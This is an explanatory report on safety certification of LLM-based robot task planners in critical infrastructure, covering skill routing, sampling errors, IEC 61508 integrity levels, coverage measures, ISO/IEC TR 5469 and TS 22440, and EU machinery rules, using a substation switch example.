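# Safety certification of LLM-based robot task planners in critical infrastructure

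## How a robot turns an instruction into action, and where such robots work

Robots already patrol power stations, substations, refineries and chemical works, where they read gauges, take thermal images and enter areas where heat, radiation or high voltage would endanger people. Most of them repeat routes that an engineer recorded or programmed. With a newer kind, a worker types or speaks a request in ordinary language, and software called the *task planner* turns it into a sequence of actions. The planner uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Each action, such as "go to bay 3" or "read gauge", is a *skill*, and the details that vary between uses (which bay, which gauge) are its parameters.

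If a machine's failure could injure someone or cut off a town's power, its builders and operators usually have to show, often to an outside assessor, that it behaves as specified and that dangerous failures are rare enough. Safety certification is the formal way of showing this. LLMs are hard to certify because no engineer wrote their behaviour rule by rule, and the same request may produce different output on different days. How much this matters depends on what the LLM does inside the robot and what the rest of the software does without it.

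### A substation robot with ten skills

One example is a four-legged robot with one arm at an electricity substation, where transformers and switches connect power lines. Its software contains ten skills.

| Skill | Parameters | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| go_to | place | walks to a marked place |
| read_gauge | gauge | reads a dial and returns the value |
| take_photo | equipment | photographs it |
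| take_thermal_image | equipment | measures its surface temperature |
| record_sound | equipment | records hum or crackle |
| measure_gas | place | samples the air for leaking insulating gas |
| check_switch | switch | looks at the switch and returns "open" or "closed" |
| operate_switch | switch; open or close | moves the switch with its arm |
| send_report | text, recipient | sends a message to staff |
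| return_to_dock | none | goes back to its charger |

Nine of these move the robot or handle information, and only operate_switch changes the state of the grid. Suppose switch 3, in bay 3, is a disconnector, which isolates equipment for maintenance but cannot interrupt a heavy current. Opening it while it is carrying load draws an electric arc that can wreck the equipment and burn anyone nearby.

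An engineer in the control room wants to know the position of that switch, and might ask in any of these ways:

- "Is switch 3 open?"
- "Check the position of the bay 3 disconnector."
- "Go and see whether three is open yet."

All three need check_switch. "Open switch 3" uses all but one of the words in the first question, but it needs operate_switch. The engineer's question is a *legitimate instruction*: an authorised person may give it, the robot can carry it out, and it is safe in the present state of the site. "Open switch 3" is legitimate only if the load is off and the speaker has the authority to give the instruction. *Routing* is the planner's choice of skill and parameters for an instruction, or its choice to refuse or ask. An assessor would like to know that the planner has *routing coverage*, meaning that every legitimate instruction reaches a correct skill however someone words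 it.

The list is made up, but real ones are similar. For example, the planner in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) has four skills: inspecting, monitoring, spraying liquid, and operating valves and switches.

### From sentence to motion

If the engineer speaks, the first stage converts the speech to text. The home robot in the *Hibikino-Musashi@Home 2026 Team Description Paper* (2026) uses a speech recognition model, Whisper, for this. If the model transcribes "three" incorrectly, no later stage can easily detect the error. Typed commands skip this stage.

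The planner next interprets the instruction. The text alone does not settle which object "three" is, so the planner's input also includes context. For the home robot, this is a description of the robot's role, information about its surroundings and a list of 12 skills. An energy site requires richer context. *A Hierarchical LLM-Based Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Orchestration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for power-plant maintenance that uses a model of the site, M. This model contains the objects there, the relations between them (what is near or connected to what), and policies about which robot may do which kind of work. With M in its input, the LLM can translate "circuit breaker room" into node_43 on the robot's map. Interpretation produces a goal with its objects identified.

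The planner then picks the skill: the LLM outputs a function call, a short piece of structured text such as check_switch(switch_3). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Real-Time Action Verification in Physical AI*, built this stage at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute with Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a device with 8 GB of memory. An ordinary program, the function registry, receives the call, confirms that the function exists, adjusts any argument outside safe bounds and translates the result into the robot's own command format. This check catches a skill that does not exist or a speed that is too high, but it cannot catch operate_switch(switch_3, open) when the engineer only asked a question, because that call is well formed.

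Most requests require a plan, which is a sequence of skills. Lee and colleagues write the planner as a function, T = f(C, M, A), where C is the command, M is the site model and A is the set of available robots. The function returns a list of sub-tasks T = {t₁, …, tₙ}, each a triplet of robot, skill and target object. For the switch question, there is only one robot on site, so the list can omit the robot and would be go_to(bay_3), check_switch(switch_3), send_report(position, control room). Getting this order wrong would waste a walk, but in "Cut off the power and check voltage", one of Lee and colleagues' own examples, the correct order keeps the job safe.

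LLMs now handle interpretation, choice of skill and planning, often in a single pass through the model, so an outside observer cannot tell a misunderstanding from a bad choice. The LLM is not involved in the stage below, motion control, which takes a skill, its parameters and live sensor readings and sends commands to the motors many times a second. In Lee and colleagues' system, a laser-based mapping and navigation program drives the mobile base, while a separate neural network, trained on human demonstrations, moves the arms in short bursts of action.

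When a skill finishes or fails, a message such as "I can't pick up something while my hand is full" becomes part of the LLM's next input, and the planner may revise the plan. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and updating memory. It notes that, beyond the risk of a single wrong answer, errors can build up from one turn to the next and some actions cannot be undone.

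Stop functions run alongside the chain and do not depend on the planner. They halt the robot in response to sensor data, for example when the laser scanner on Lee and colleagues' mobile base detects an obstacle inside a minimum distance. This kind of stop protects a person in the robot's path, but it does not halt an arm that is moving normally toward the wrong switch.

This division of labour goes back to SayCan, which Google researchers presented in 2022. Its language model scored every skill on a fixed list by how well the skill's description fitted as the next step towards the request. A second model, trained on robot experience, estimated each skill's chance of success from the robot's current position. The robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two scores, then repeated the procedure. Inner Monologue, a follow-up from the same year, added the feedback by putting descriptions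 of the scene and reports of success or failure into the language model's input.

### Models that output motions directly

A vision-language-action model generates movements directly, without first naming a skill. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model that uses pretrained knowledge of images and text to generate robot actions from camera views and an instruction. Given the instruction "Is switch 3 open?", for example, it outputs joint or gripper movements. A skill-calling robot produces a line of text before it moves, and a program can log that text, compare it with a list or block it. This is the most convenient place for an assessor to check the robot, and a direct model lacks it because a stream of joint positions is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues chose the skill-based design partly because they regard the randomness and imprecision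 of direct models as an unacceptable risk near high voltage.

The boundary has become less clear in 2026. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) distinguishes three ways a general-purpose model can control a robot: it can call skills, send movement targets directly to the low-level controller, or write a small program that does the work of a skill. One robot may use all three within a single task. Qin and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the second route with no task-specific training, controlled a robot arm successfully in an average of 22.48% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks. The best of the five purpose-trained models they list succeeded in 19.34%. Astra's result is impressive for a general model, but its success rate is far too low for a live substation. A planner that can use the second or third route can also produce behaviour that is not on any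 list of skills.

### Why operators want language input

Robots hardly need language instructions for a fixed daily round. An operator drives Spot, the four-legged robot made by the US company Boston Dynamics, around the site once, and its Autowalk feature records the route so that the robot can repeat it, according to *Boston Dynamics Spot, Stretch and Atlas*, a guide from the workflow software company Tallyfy. Language instructions become attractive for jobs outside this routine. Kim and colleagues consider emergencies in nuclear plants, where prepared responses may not fit or may not exist, and staff would otherwise have to devise new control procedures under time pressure.

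LLM-based planners also reduce programming effort. Conventional task software has to be written by someone with the right training, who specifies each state the robot can be in and each transition between states. When engineers at Boston Dynamics connected Spot to Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 model, they wrote a handful of small tools (go to a place, take a picture, identify, grasp and put down an object) and left the sequencing to the model, which then worked from handwritten instructions on a whiteboard. They describe the time saved as huge. A shift worker with no programming experience could have written those instructions in their own words. This freedom of wording makes the system useful, but it also means that nobody can list all the system's inputs in advance.

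### Why an LLM's output is hard to predict

Some of the variation is deliberate. An LLM produces text in small pieces, tokens, and at each step gives every possible next token a score z. Software converts the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

and draws one token at random according to them. The setting τ, the temperature, controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. Suppose, treating each skill name as one token, that "Is switch 3 open?" gives check_switch a probability of 97% and operate_switch 3% when τ is 1. The robot would then move the switch about three times in every hundred such questions. Halving τ squares the odds and brings this down to about one in a thousand. At τ = 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token, which makes the output nearly repeatable (rounding differences on shared servers can still tip a close call). Repeatable is not the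 same as correct, though. If some unusual phrasing happens to put operate_switch on top, the robot will now get that phrasing wrong every time.

The scores depend on the wording of the whole input, not just the engineer's sentence. The Boston Dynamics engineers found that the tool description "take a picture" did not produce the behaviour they expected. They had to explain which camera to use and when, and small changes in wording gave noticeably better results. In a more controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues gave four models the same 60 commands and identical facts about a building, once as prose and once as structured data. The best model planned 85.0% of the commands correctly from the prose and 91.7% from the structured data, a difference of four commands; the smallest model scored 58.3% both times. Sixty commands are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. The input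 can also change between actions. Kim and colleagues' system includes the outcome of the previous action in the input, so the same instruction can come with different context after a failed step than after a successful one.

The model may also change after it has been tested. Boston Dynamics advertises that it continuously refines the models that interpret Spot's inspection images, in the cloud and without any action by the customer. That may well be welcome for reading gauges, but if a planner were updated this way, last month's tests would have covered a different program from the one now choosing skills. Both Korean groups ran their models locally, which at least lets an operator freeze the version.

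### Where such robots work in late 2026

Commercial robots at infrastructure sites now use language models mainly to interpret what the robot sees. The publicly documented systems in which an LLM chooses the robot's next action are trials and demonstrations. Boston Dynamics' Spot is the clearest example of commercial use, and Tallyfy reports that customers have over 1,500 of them. On 8 April 2026, Boston Dynamics switched all users of its AIVI-Learning inspection service, which reads gauges and sight glasses and looks for spills and debris, to Google's Gemini models. In its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), the company warns buyers of the visual inspection subscription that the output may be wrong and that they should verify it independently before basing decisions on it.

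Ordinary programs can already dispatch Boston Dynamics' Spot robot. The next step is for AI agents to do so, but this is not yet documented in practice. In August, Boston Dynamics (2026) promoted release 5.2 of its software with AI-driven workflows that send Spot where it is needed. By October, however, Tallyfy could find no published documentation for the interface AI agents would use.

Other fleets are growing, largely for inspection. The Swiss firm ANYbotics has begun to deliver ANYmal X, a legged robot for potentially explosive atmospheres, to customers including Equinor and DSM-Firmenich, according to Marine Technology News' *ANYbotics Unleashes Four-Legged AI Robot for Oil and Gas Inspections* (2026). The numbers are larger in China, where an internal State Grid plan calls for buying 8,500 machines for about 6.8 billion yuan, including 5,000 robot dogs and 500 humanoids for work on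 live lines, according to Lin's article on power-grid robots, *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (2026). Inspection and temperature measurement come first; live-line operation and complex repairs remain unsolved. Wang Yongli, a researcher Lin interviewed, says that in the technology's mature form, which is still to come, large models will handle understanding and decisions while robots execute. State Grid Changzhou Power Supply Company's *AI Empowers Substation Maintenance, Boosting Efficiency by 40%* (2026) reports that an LLM already drafts repair procedures for human staff at working substations around Changzhou, and that the company plans to explore links to inspection robots.

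The trials come closer to the substation example. Lee and colleagues used a full-size distribution panel in an ordinary building, because safety rules bar robot experiments in operating power plants. Their robot completed the switch-off operation in 16 of 20 attempts. It failed when its grip slipped or it didn't finish a turn, so a correctly routed instruction can still leave a switch half-moved. Kim and colleagues ran their nuclear trial on a flat indoor floor with a small robot dog. Commands for one movement succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, commands for three in 13, and commands for five in none. They attribute the decline to small errors of position and balance that accumulate between movements, not to the language model, but their success counts cover the whole chain and so don't distinguish movement errors from the model's errors. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* shows a newer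 model directing Spot's navigation and arm to fetch a snack. Boston Dynamics calls its own earlier demonstration, in which Spot tidied shoes in a living room, experimental and "not a hardened application".

Robotic switch operation is also starting to move out of the laboratory. In November 2026, China Southern Power Grid held the practical round of a robot contest at a training base in Dongguan (Lin, 2026, *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操*). Robots from fifteen teams had to inspect substation equipment, test for voltage before a meter replacement, and carry out an emergency power cut.

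## What functional safety standards require

A *safety function* brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a particular hazard arises. An example is the stop that halts a robot when its laser scanner detects a person nearby. *Functional safety* is the part of overall safety that depends on safety functions carried out by electronics or software. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued in 1998 and last revised in 2010. Certification under IEC 61508 starts with a hazard and reaches software only several steps later. The requirements for an LLM planner therefore depend largely on whether any safety function relies on it.

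### Certifying a safety function for switch 3

The standard sets out 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning. Lundteigen's lecture notes, *Functional Safety* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 2026), group them into risk analysis, planning, design and operation. Suppose a substation's robot must never open switch 3 while current flows through it.

The first step is a hazard analysis, in which the people who design, run and maintain the equipment work out what could go wrong and why. They look at the robot, the switches it can reach, and the ordinary control system that tells the robot what to do, which here includes the planner. They would record that the robot could cause an arc by opening switch 3 under load. A careful group would also record the less obvious hazard that the robot could report the switch as open when it is closed, leading a worker to start on live equipment.

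In the risk assessment, the group then estimates how often each event would happen and how severe it would be, and compares the result with a limit set by the authorities, the company or society. If the limit is one arc accident in 1,000 years, and the group expects the robot to attempt a loaded opening once every two years, safeguards must stop at least 499 of every 500 attempts.

Engineers write down what a safety function must do in a safety requirements specification. For example, the specification might require a bolt to lock the handle of switch 3 while a sensor detects current in the line. IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for process plants, requires the specification to include more than two dozen items, among them the safe state, the expected frequency of demands, the permitted response time and the acceptable rate of false trips.

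The function also receives a *safety integrity level* (SIL), one of four grades of required reliability. The locking bolt may fail on at most one attempt in 500 (a probability of 0.002), which puts it in SIL 2. The engineers then choose a sensor, a controller and a bolt, calculate how often the combination will fail, and develop the controller's program using methods suited to that SIL.

Verification checks the output of each phase against its input, for example the code against the design. Validation checks the finished system against the safety requirements, on site before start-up. Someone puts current through the line, for instance, and confirms that the handle will not move. An independent assessor, often from an outside company, then reviews the work. According to Lundteigen, the assessor spot-checks the main documents and questions the people involved, typically during a visit of one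 or two days after a few days' preparation. IEC 61511 requires one such assessment before start-up and more at intervals during operation, for example every five years.

Later changes go through the same process. Before anyone alters the program, replaces the sensor or changes a test interval, a team has to look for reasons not to make the change, then return to whichever phase it affects. Even a new trip value can require the team to revisit the hazard analysis.

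### The failure targets

IEC 61508 states its targets in two ways. If a function has to act less than once a year on average, the target is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). If it acts once a year or more, or works continuously, the target is the frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). A function cuts the risk by a factor of 1/PFD, and the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the range for each level.

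Machine builders may instead use ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It grades control functions by *performance level* (PL), from a to e, on the same hourly scale.

| SIL | Failures per demand (PFD) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
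| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b, c |
| none | – | – | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |

The boundary between performance levels b and c is 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A SIL 2 function that works continuously may fail dangerously about once every 114 to 1,140 years. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and run, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

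The planner's error rate affects how often the locking bolt is needed. At the earlier example's error rate of 3%, ten questions a day about the switch lead to about 110 wrong attempts a year to move it. At half the temperature, the lower error rate of one in a thousand still leads to three or four. Both figures are well above the group's estimate of one every two years, and both move the bolt into the hourly column. With so many demands, almost any dangerous failure of the bolt would soon lead to an accident, so the bolt may fail dangerously only once in 1,000 years. That is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is within SIL 2 but close to SIL 3. The planner doesn't need a SIL for any of this, but a bad estimate of its error rate would give the bolt the wrong target.

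### Who issues a certificate, and for what

Independent companies issue the certificates, and the best known are Exida and the German TÜV companies. Most of their certificates cover a component, such as a sensor, valve or controller, which the manufacturer can sell to many plants. For example, TÜV Süd has certified ABB's AC 800M safety controller, together with the working methods in its safety manual.

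A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to final action, so a SIL 2 certificate for a sensor means only that the sensor is fit for use in a SIL 2 function. The 2025 draft of the next edition makes this explicit. The standard can apply to part of a safety function but does not give that part a final SIL, according to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a notice from the British standards body BSI.

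A certificate can also cover a machine. SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, certified a robot arm to the robot standard ISO 10218-1 and to ISO 13849-1 (Mantis Robotics, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849*, 2026). The manufacturer says that all 47 of the arm's safety functions, which detect people and objects nearby and adjust the arm's speed, reach performance level d (PL d). Such a certificate does not cover whether the arm will turn the right switch.

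The owner of an installation is responsible for every phase, including those a contractor carries out. The evidence is the site's own validation and the independent assessment, which ends in a report whose findings named people must follow up. A bay with a certified arm, controller and sensor can still be unsafe if someone wires the sensor to the wrong line.

### Random and systematic failure

Engineers can estimate the rate of *random* failures, such as a relay contact welding shut or a sensor drifting, by counting them across thousands of similar parts in service. The PFD and PFH figures come mainly from these rates. A *systematic* failure comes from a mistake in specification, design, installation or use, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. A program with one wrong line may run correctly for years and then fail every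 time a certain combination of inputs occurs.

IEC 61508 bases its assessment of software mainly on how it was developed, because component statistics cannot supply a failure rate for a new program. Part 3, which covers software, grades techniques for each SIL from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". For instance, it highly recommends a programming language that lets the compiler check data types at every level, and automatic analysis of error-prone code at SIL 3 and 4. Product manuals turn such entries into bans. ABB's controller, for example, accepts a text-based programming language for safety functions only if the code contains no loops. Ladkin, a system safety specialist, counts over 50 documentation requirements for code under part 3 in a mailing-list post, *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

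For hardware, a long record of use can replace some of this evidence. Lundteigen cites Exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would take 3.4 years to reach. A software upgrade can invalidate the record, so an LLM that its supplier upgrades every few months would never accumulate one.

An LLM's errors can look random because its tokens are sampled, but they come from the model's learned preferences, which are identical in every copy. A second copy of a planner has the same misunderstandings as the first, so it doesn't protect against failure the way a second current sensor does. Comparing the two copies' answers catches an error only when sampling produces it in one and not the other.

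Many engineers raised similar doubts when programmable controllers arrived in safety systems, which had used electromechanical relays until the 1980s. According to Lundteigen, they found software harder to understand and verify, thought it too easy to modify, and had no accepted way of developing it. All of these objections now apply to LLMs. Industry overcame them for controllers by restricting the software to limited languages, certified libraries and small modules, so that people could review it. Such restrictions are harder to apply to a model that is useful because it accepts almost any sentence.

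### Structural coverage and diagnostic coverage

Testers use *structural coverage* to measure how much of a program their tests have run. Suppose the bolt's program should unlock the handle only if there is no current and a supervisor has given permission, but a programmer has typed OR where the rule needs AND:

unlock = no_current OR permission

Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once. One test, with permission and no current, achieves this, and the program gives the right answer. Branch coverage requires every decision to come out both ways. Adding a second test, with current and without permission, achieves this, and the program is right again. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest common measure, requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. The testers must therefore also try permission with current still flowing,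 and the handle unlocks when it should stay locked. For *n* conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ.

Assessors expect stricter test coverage at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The Rust Project's *Safety-Critical Rust*, a plan for making the programming language Rust usable in certified systems, assigns branch coverage to SIL 1 and 2 and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to SIL 4. Full coverage shows that the tests exercised all the existing code, but it cannot reveal a condition that nobody thought to include, such as a check for a colleague still working in the bay.

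This measure is nearly meaningless for an LLM. The program that runs the model performs the same arithmetic for almost every input, so a few requests may cover most of its lines. The choice between check_switch and operate_switch depends on the model's weights, about four billion numbers in the small Qwen3-4B planner from the Korean nuclear trial. A test report could therefore show 100% coverage without showing whether the planner interprets a question correctly.

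*Diagnostic coverage* concerns hardware. It is the share of dangerous failures that a device's automatic self-tests detect:

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU),

where λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect and λ_DU the rate of those they miss. If the current sensor has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours and its self-tests catch 90, its diagnostic coverage is 90%. IEC 61508 also uses a related figure, the *safe failure fraction*, which counts harmless failures as well, meaning those that bring the system to its safe state. With 50 of these per billion hours, the sensor's fraction is (90 + 50)/150, or 93%. For a device with its own processor, that is enough for SIL 2 without a backup. Without the self-tests it would be 50/150, or 33%, and the standard would not allow the sensor to work alone at any level.

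Self-tests can find a memory fault in the planner's computer, but they can't detect that operate_switch is the wrong answer to a question, because the computer is working properly when it produces that answer.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Lundteigen states that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an Analog Devices engineer, the wording is slightly softer, with part 3 listing AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer who uses a "not recommended" technique has to justify it. The other software requirements still apply at SIL 1, and Lundteigen identifies four that AI has trouble meeting: the specification must be correct, whereas training data only implies one; the design must be free of built-in faults; the software must be simple enough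 to understand; and its behaviour must be predictable.

The third edition had not appeared by early December 2026. Voting on the final text of part 1 closed on 13 November, according to the project entry from IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new part 1 clarifies how far its scope extends to AI, but the entry describes no new design requirements for AI. The 2025 draft sorted AI software into three classes, according to how far existing safety methods can deal with it. According to BSI's notice, the draft applied directly to class I, but to class II only together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It offered no route for class III. It allowed SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class, so a buyer could be offered a SIL-rated computer running an unrated planner.

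Part 3 is changing too. IEC (2026) lists new requirements for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and separate guidance for data-driven systems. These additions do not give LLMs a way to meet the standard. Ladkin wrote in July 2025 that nobody he knew on the project could see how a deep neural network would fulfil part 3, and that many of them were working on TS 22440 instead. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, says that AI development methods differ so much from those in the standards that developers will need other safety arguments, and that no agreed norms of good practice exist yet.

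### Standards for robots and for particular sites

Robot standards add requirements specific to the machine. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, with the 2011 edition. Manufacturers must now assess risk using the method in ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms that weigh at most 10 kg, exert no more than 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s. Their safety functions need PL b or SIL 1. All other arms are in class II, and theirs need PL d or SIL 2. New or expanded safety functions include limits on stopping time and distance, and *monitored standstill*, which checks that a stationary robot stays still.

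ISO 10218-1 excludes nuclear facilities, explosive atmospheres and extreme climates. It is also a poor fit for walking robots because it does not cover the risks of moving around a site. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, which covers personal and commercial uses and sets requirements for physical contact with people. A second edition, intended to replace the 2014 one, is in final approval at ISO. BSI notes that ISO 13482 does not address robots in industrial environments.

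ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. Cutting the power usually puts a fixed-base machine in a safe state, but a four-legged robot may fall over, possibly onto someone or into equipment. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028. ISO lists it as a committee draft. According to the German standards body DIN's entry for *prEN ISO 25785-1*, the draft excludes nuclear environments, potentially explosive environments and strong magnetic fields. It therefore would not cover the Korean nuclear trial's robot dog when it works in a reactor building, or ANYmal X in the potentially explosive atmospheres for which ANYbotics built it.

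Site standards also apply. IEC 61511 covers safety systems in refineries, chemical works and other process plants. IEC 61513 is the main standard for nuclear instrumentation and control, and IEC 60880 covers the software. Lundteigen's overview of sector standards has no entry for electricity grids, so a substation project would probably start from IEC 61508 and the machinery standards. No published robot standard covers all of the one-armed walking robot in the example.

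### An LLM planner at each step

Choosing the right switch is a safety function if the site relies on the planner to do it and nothing else would prevent an arc. If the bolt prevents the arc, the planner is part of the ordinary control system.

| Step | Site relies on the planner for safety | Planner has no safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | costly | costly |
| Risk assessment | costly | costly |
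| Safety requirements | fails | does not apply |
| Integrity level | possible | does not apply |
| Design | fails | does not apply |
| Verification | fails | does not apply |
| Validation | fails | does not apply |
| Independent assessment | fails | limited to separation |
| Change control | costly | moderate |

The first failure is in the safety requirements, and it causes several of the others. "Never open a loaded switch" is a good requirement for the robot, but the planner also needs a requirement defining which sentences are commands to open a switch, and nobody can write one that covers every wording. Designers therefore have no exact specification to build to, and a validation team can test thousands of sentences without a complete definition of a pass. A site could avoid this problem by accepting only a short list of fixed commands, but it would lose the free wording it wanted an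 LLM for.

An LLM-based planner would fail the design and verification requirements even with a perfect specification. Reviewers cannot read its weights like code, the coverage measures do not apply to them, and the 2010 edition advises against the technique from SIL 2 upwards. A SIL can still be assigned because it describes what the function needs, whether or not any planner can deliver it. An independent assessor could inspect the project but would have to report that it does not meet the requirements of part 3.

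Change control mostly takes money and discipline. The operator can keep a fixed copy of the model, its settings and its prompt, and repeat the tests after each change. Hazard analysis is harder than for a recorded patrol, because the group doing it has to consider any skill with any parameter at any time. With ten skills, this takes a long workshop. If the planner writes its own small programs, the group could not even list the possible actions.

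Most of the table does not apply to a planner that has no safety function, but this exemption has conditions. IEC 61508 requires the analysis to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years, and data must support the rate used. The planner in the example fails dangerously far more often, so the analysis must use its actual rate. The planner must also be unable to disable the bolt or change its program, and assessors check this separation between safety functions and everything else.

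Finally, every hazard needs some protection other than the planner. In the example, the bolt protects against the arc, but no device protects against a false report that switch 3 is open, which could endanger someone even if the robot's arm never moves. A site could adopt a working rule that staff test for voltage before they touch anything. The rule would then belong in the safety case, the structured argument that the site is safe enough, along with evidence that staff follow it even after the robot has been right for months.

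## Rules written for AI in safety-related machines

The current edition of IEC 61508 predates LLMs and does little more than advise against using AI. Since 2023, standards committees, the European Union and agencies of several governments have written rules or advice for AI in machines and industrial plants. The requirements in these documents depend mostly on the AI system's role in keeping people safe, so the same LLM planner can face much stricter ones at one site than at another.

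### Usage levels and technology classes

The main international reference is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It is a technical report that offers information but sets no requirements, so a company cannot certify a product to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards has an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report's classification scheme has two scales, one of which, the *usage level*, describes how close the AI comes to a safety function.

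| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the substation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | works inside a safety-related system and can decide automatically | the planner alone decides whether switch 3 may open |
| A2 | works inside a safety-related system but cannot decide automatically | a model looks for drift in the current sensor |
| B1 | helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | an LLM writes the program that controls the locking bolt |
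| B2 | helps only in development, without automatic decisions | an LLM suggests tests for that program |
| C | is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | the planner's mistakes make the bolt act more often |
| D | is outside the safety function and, through separation and control of its behaviour, cannot affect it | an LLM on a separate computer drafts patrol reports |

The other scale, the *technology class*, describes how well engineers can assure the AI. In class I, they can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough on their own, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In class III, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 uses the same three classes. One product can contain components of different classes. The software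 libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while TR 5469 says deep learning models are likely to be class II or III.

For class II, TR 5469 outlines how to produce the missing evidence. Engineers divide the AI's work into acquiring data, learning from it (training, for an LLM) and producing outputs. They list the properties they want at each stage, choose methods for achieving them, and derive acceptance criteria, with numerical thresholds where possible. They then have to show, in an overall argument, that meeting these criteria keeps the risk within the ordinary limit. A team that builds a planner on somebody else's LLM would struggle with the early stages, because the supplier chose the training data and may not disclose it.

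### The substation planner under two designs

If the site has no locking bolt and relies on the planner to keep switch 3 closed while current flows, the planner is at usage level A1. It is probably also in class III, because no known method shows that an LLM will interpret every wording correctly. A builder might argue for class II by limiting the planner to a few fixed commands and testing each one thoroughly. Without such a limit, TR 5469 provides no way to justify using the planner for this function.

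If the bolt prevents the arc, the planner still fits TR 5469's own example of level C, which is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The planner's wrong attempts to open switch 3 do this. The choice between levels C and D matters because the gap for class III extends from level A1 to level C. Level D is the only level where existing standards apply whatever the class of the AI.

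The engineers could reach level D by designing the bolt as if the robot were always trying to open the switch. The bolt's hourly target already allows for very frequent attempts, so a worse planner would not change it. If the planner also has no access to the bolt's controller, the engineers could reasonably argue that it cannot affect the safety function. An assessor might object that frequent attempts wear out the mechanism, and the engineers would need to test it for that many operations.

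With the bolt, the builder therefore needs evidence about a sensor, a controller, a piece of metal and their separation from the planner, rather than about the LLM's interpretation of language. TR 5469 also allows a model at level D to continue learning in use, whereas models at levels A1 to C must have finished learning during development.

### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning this material into TS 22440, a technical specification that will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's project entry for part 1, the requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Developers will have to use them together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and part 3 worked examples. According to a BSI proposal notice, the text applies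 to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning, and covers how security threats can affect safety.

Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* entered the work programme on 6 May 2024, according to their catalogue entries. The latest recorded step in the series was the close of voting and comments on the committee draft of part 3 on 11 April 2026, according to that part's entry. A committee draft can still change substantially. For now, a developer who wants to use the class II route in the draft of IEC 61508 has to work from unfinished text.

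### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will bind manufacturers sooner. From 20 January 2027, new machines on the EU market must comply with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation covers the substation robot but excludes high-voltage switchgear such as switch 3. A utility that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer.

Anyone who adds an LLM planner to a purchased robot may also have to assess the robot's conformity again. They must do so if the addition is a "substantial modification", that is, if the robot's manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for protective devices that require changes to the robot's safety controls.

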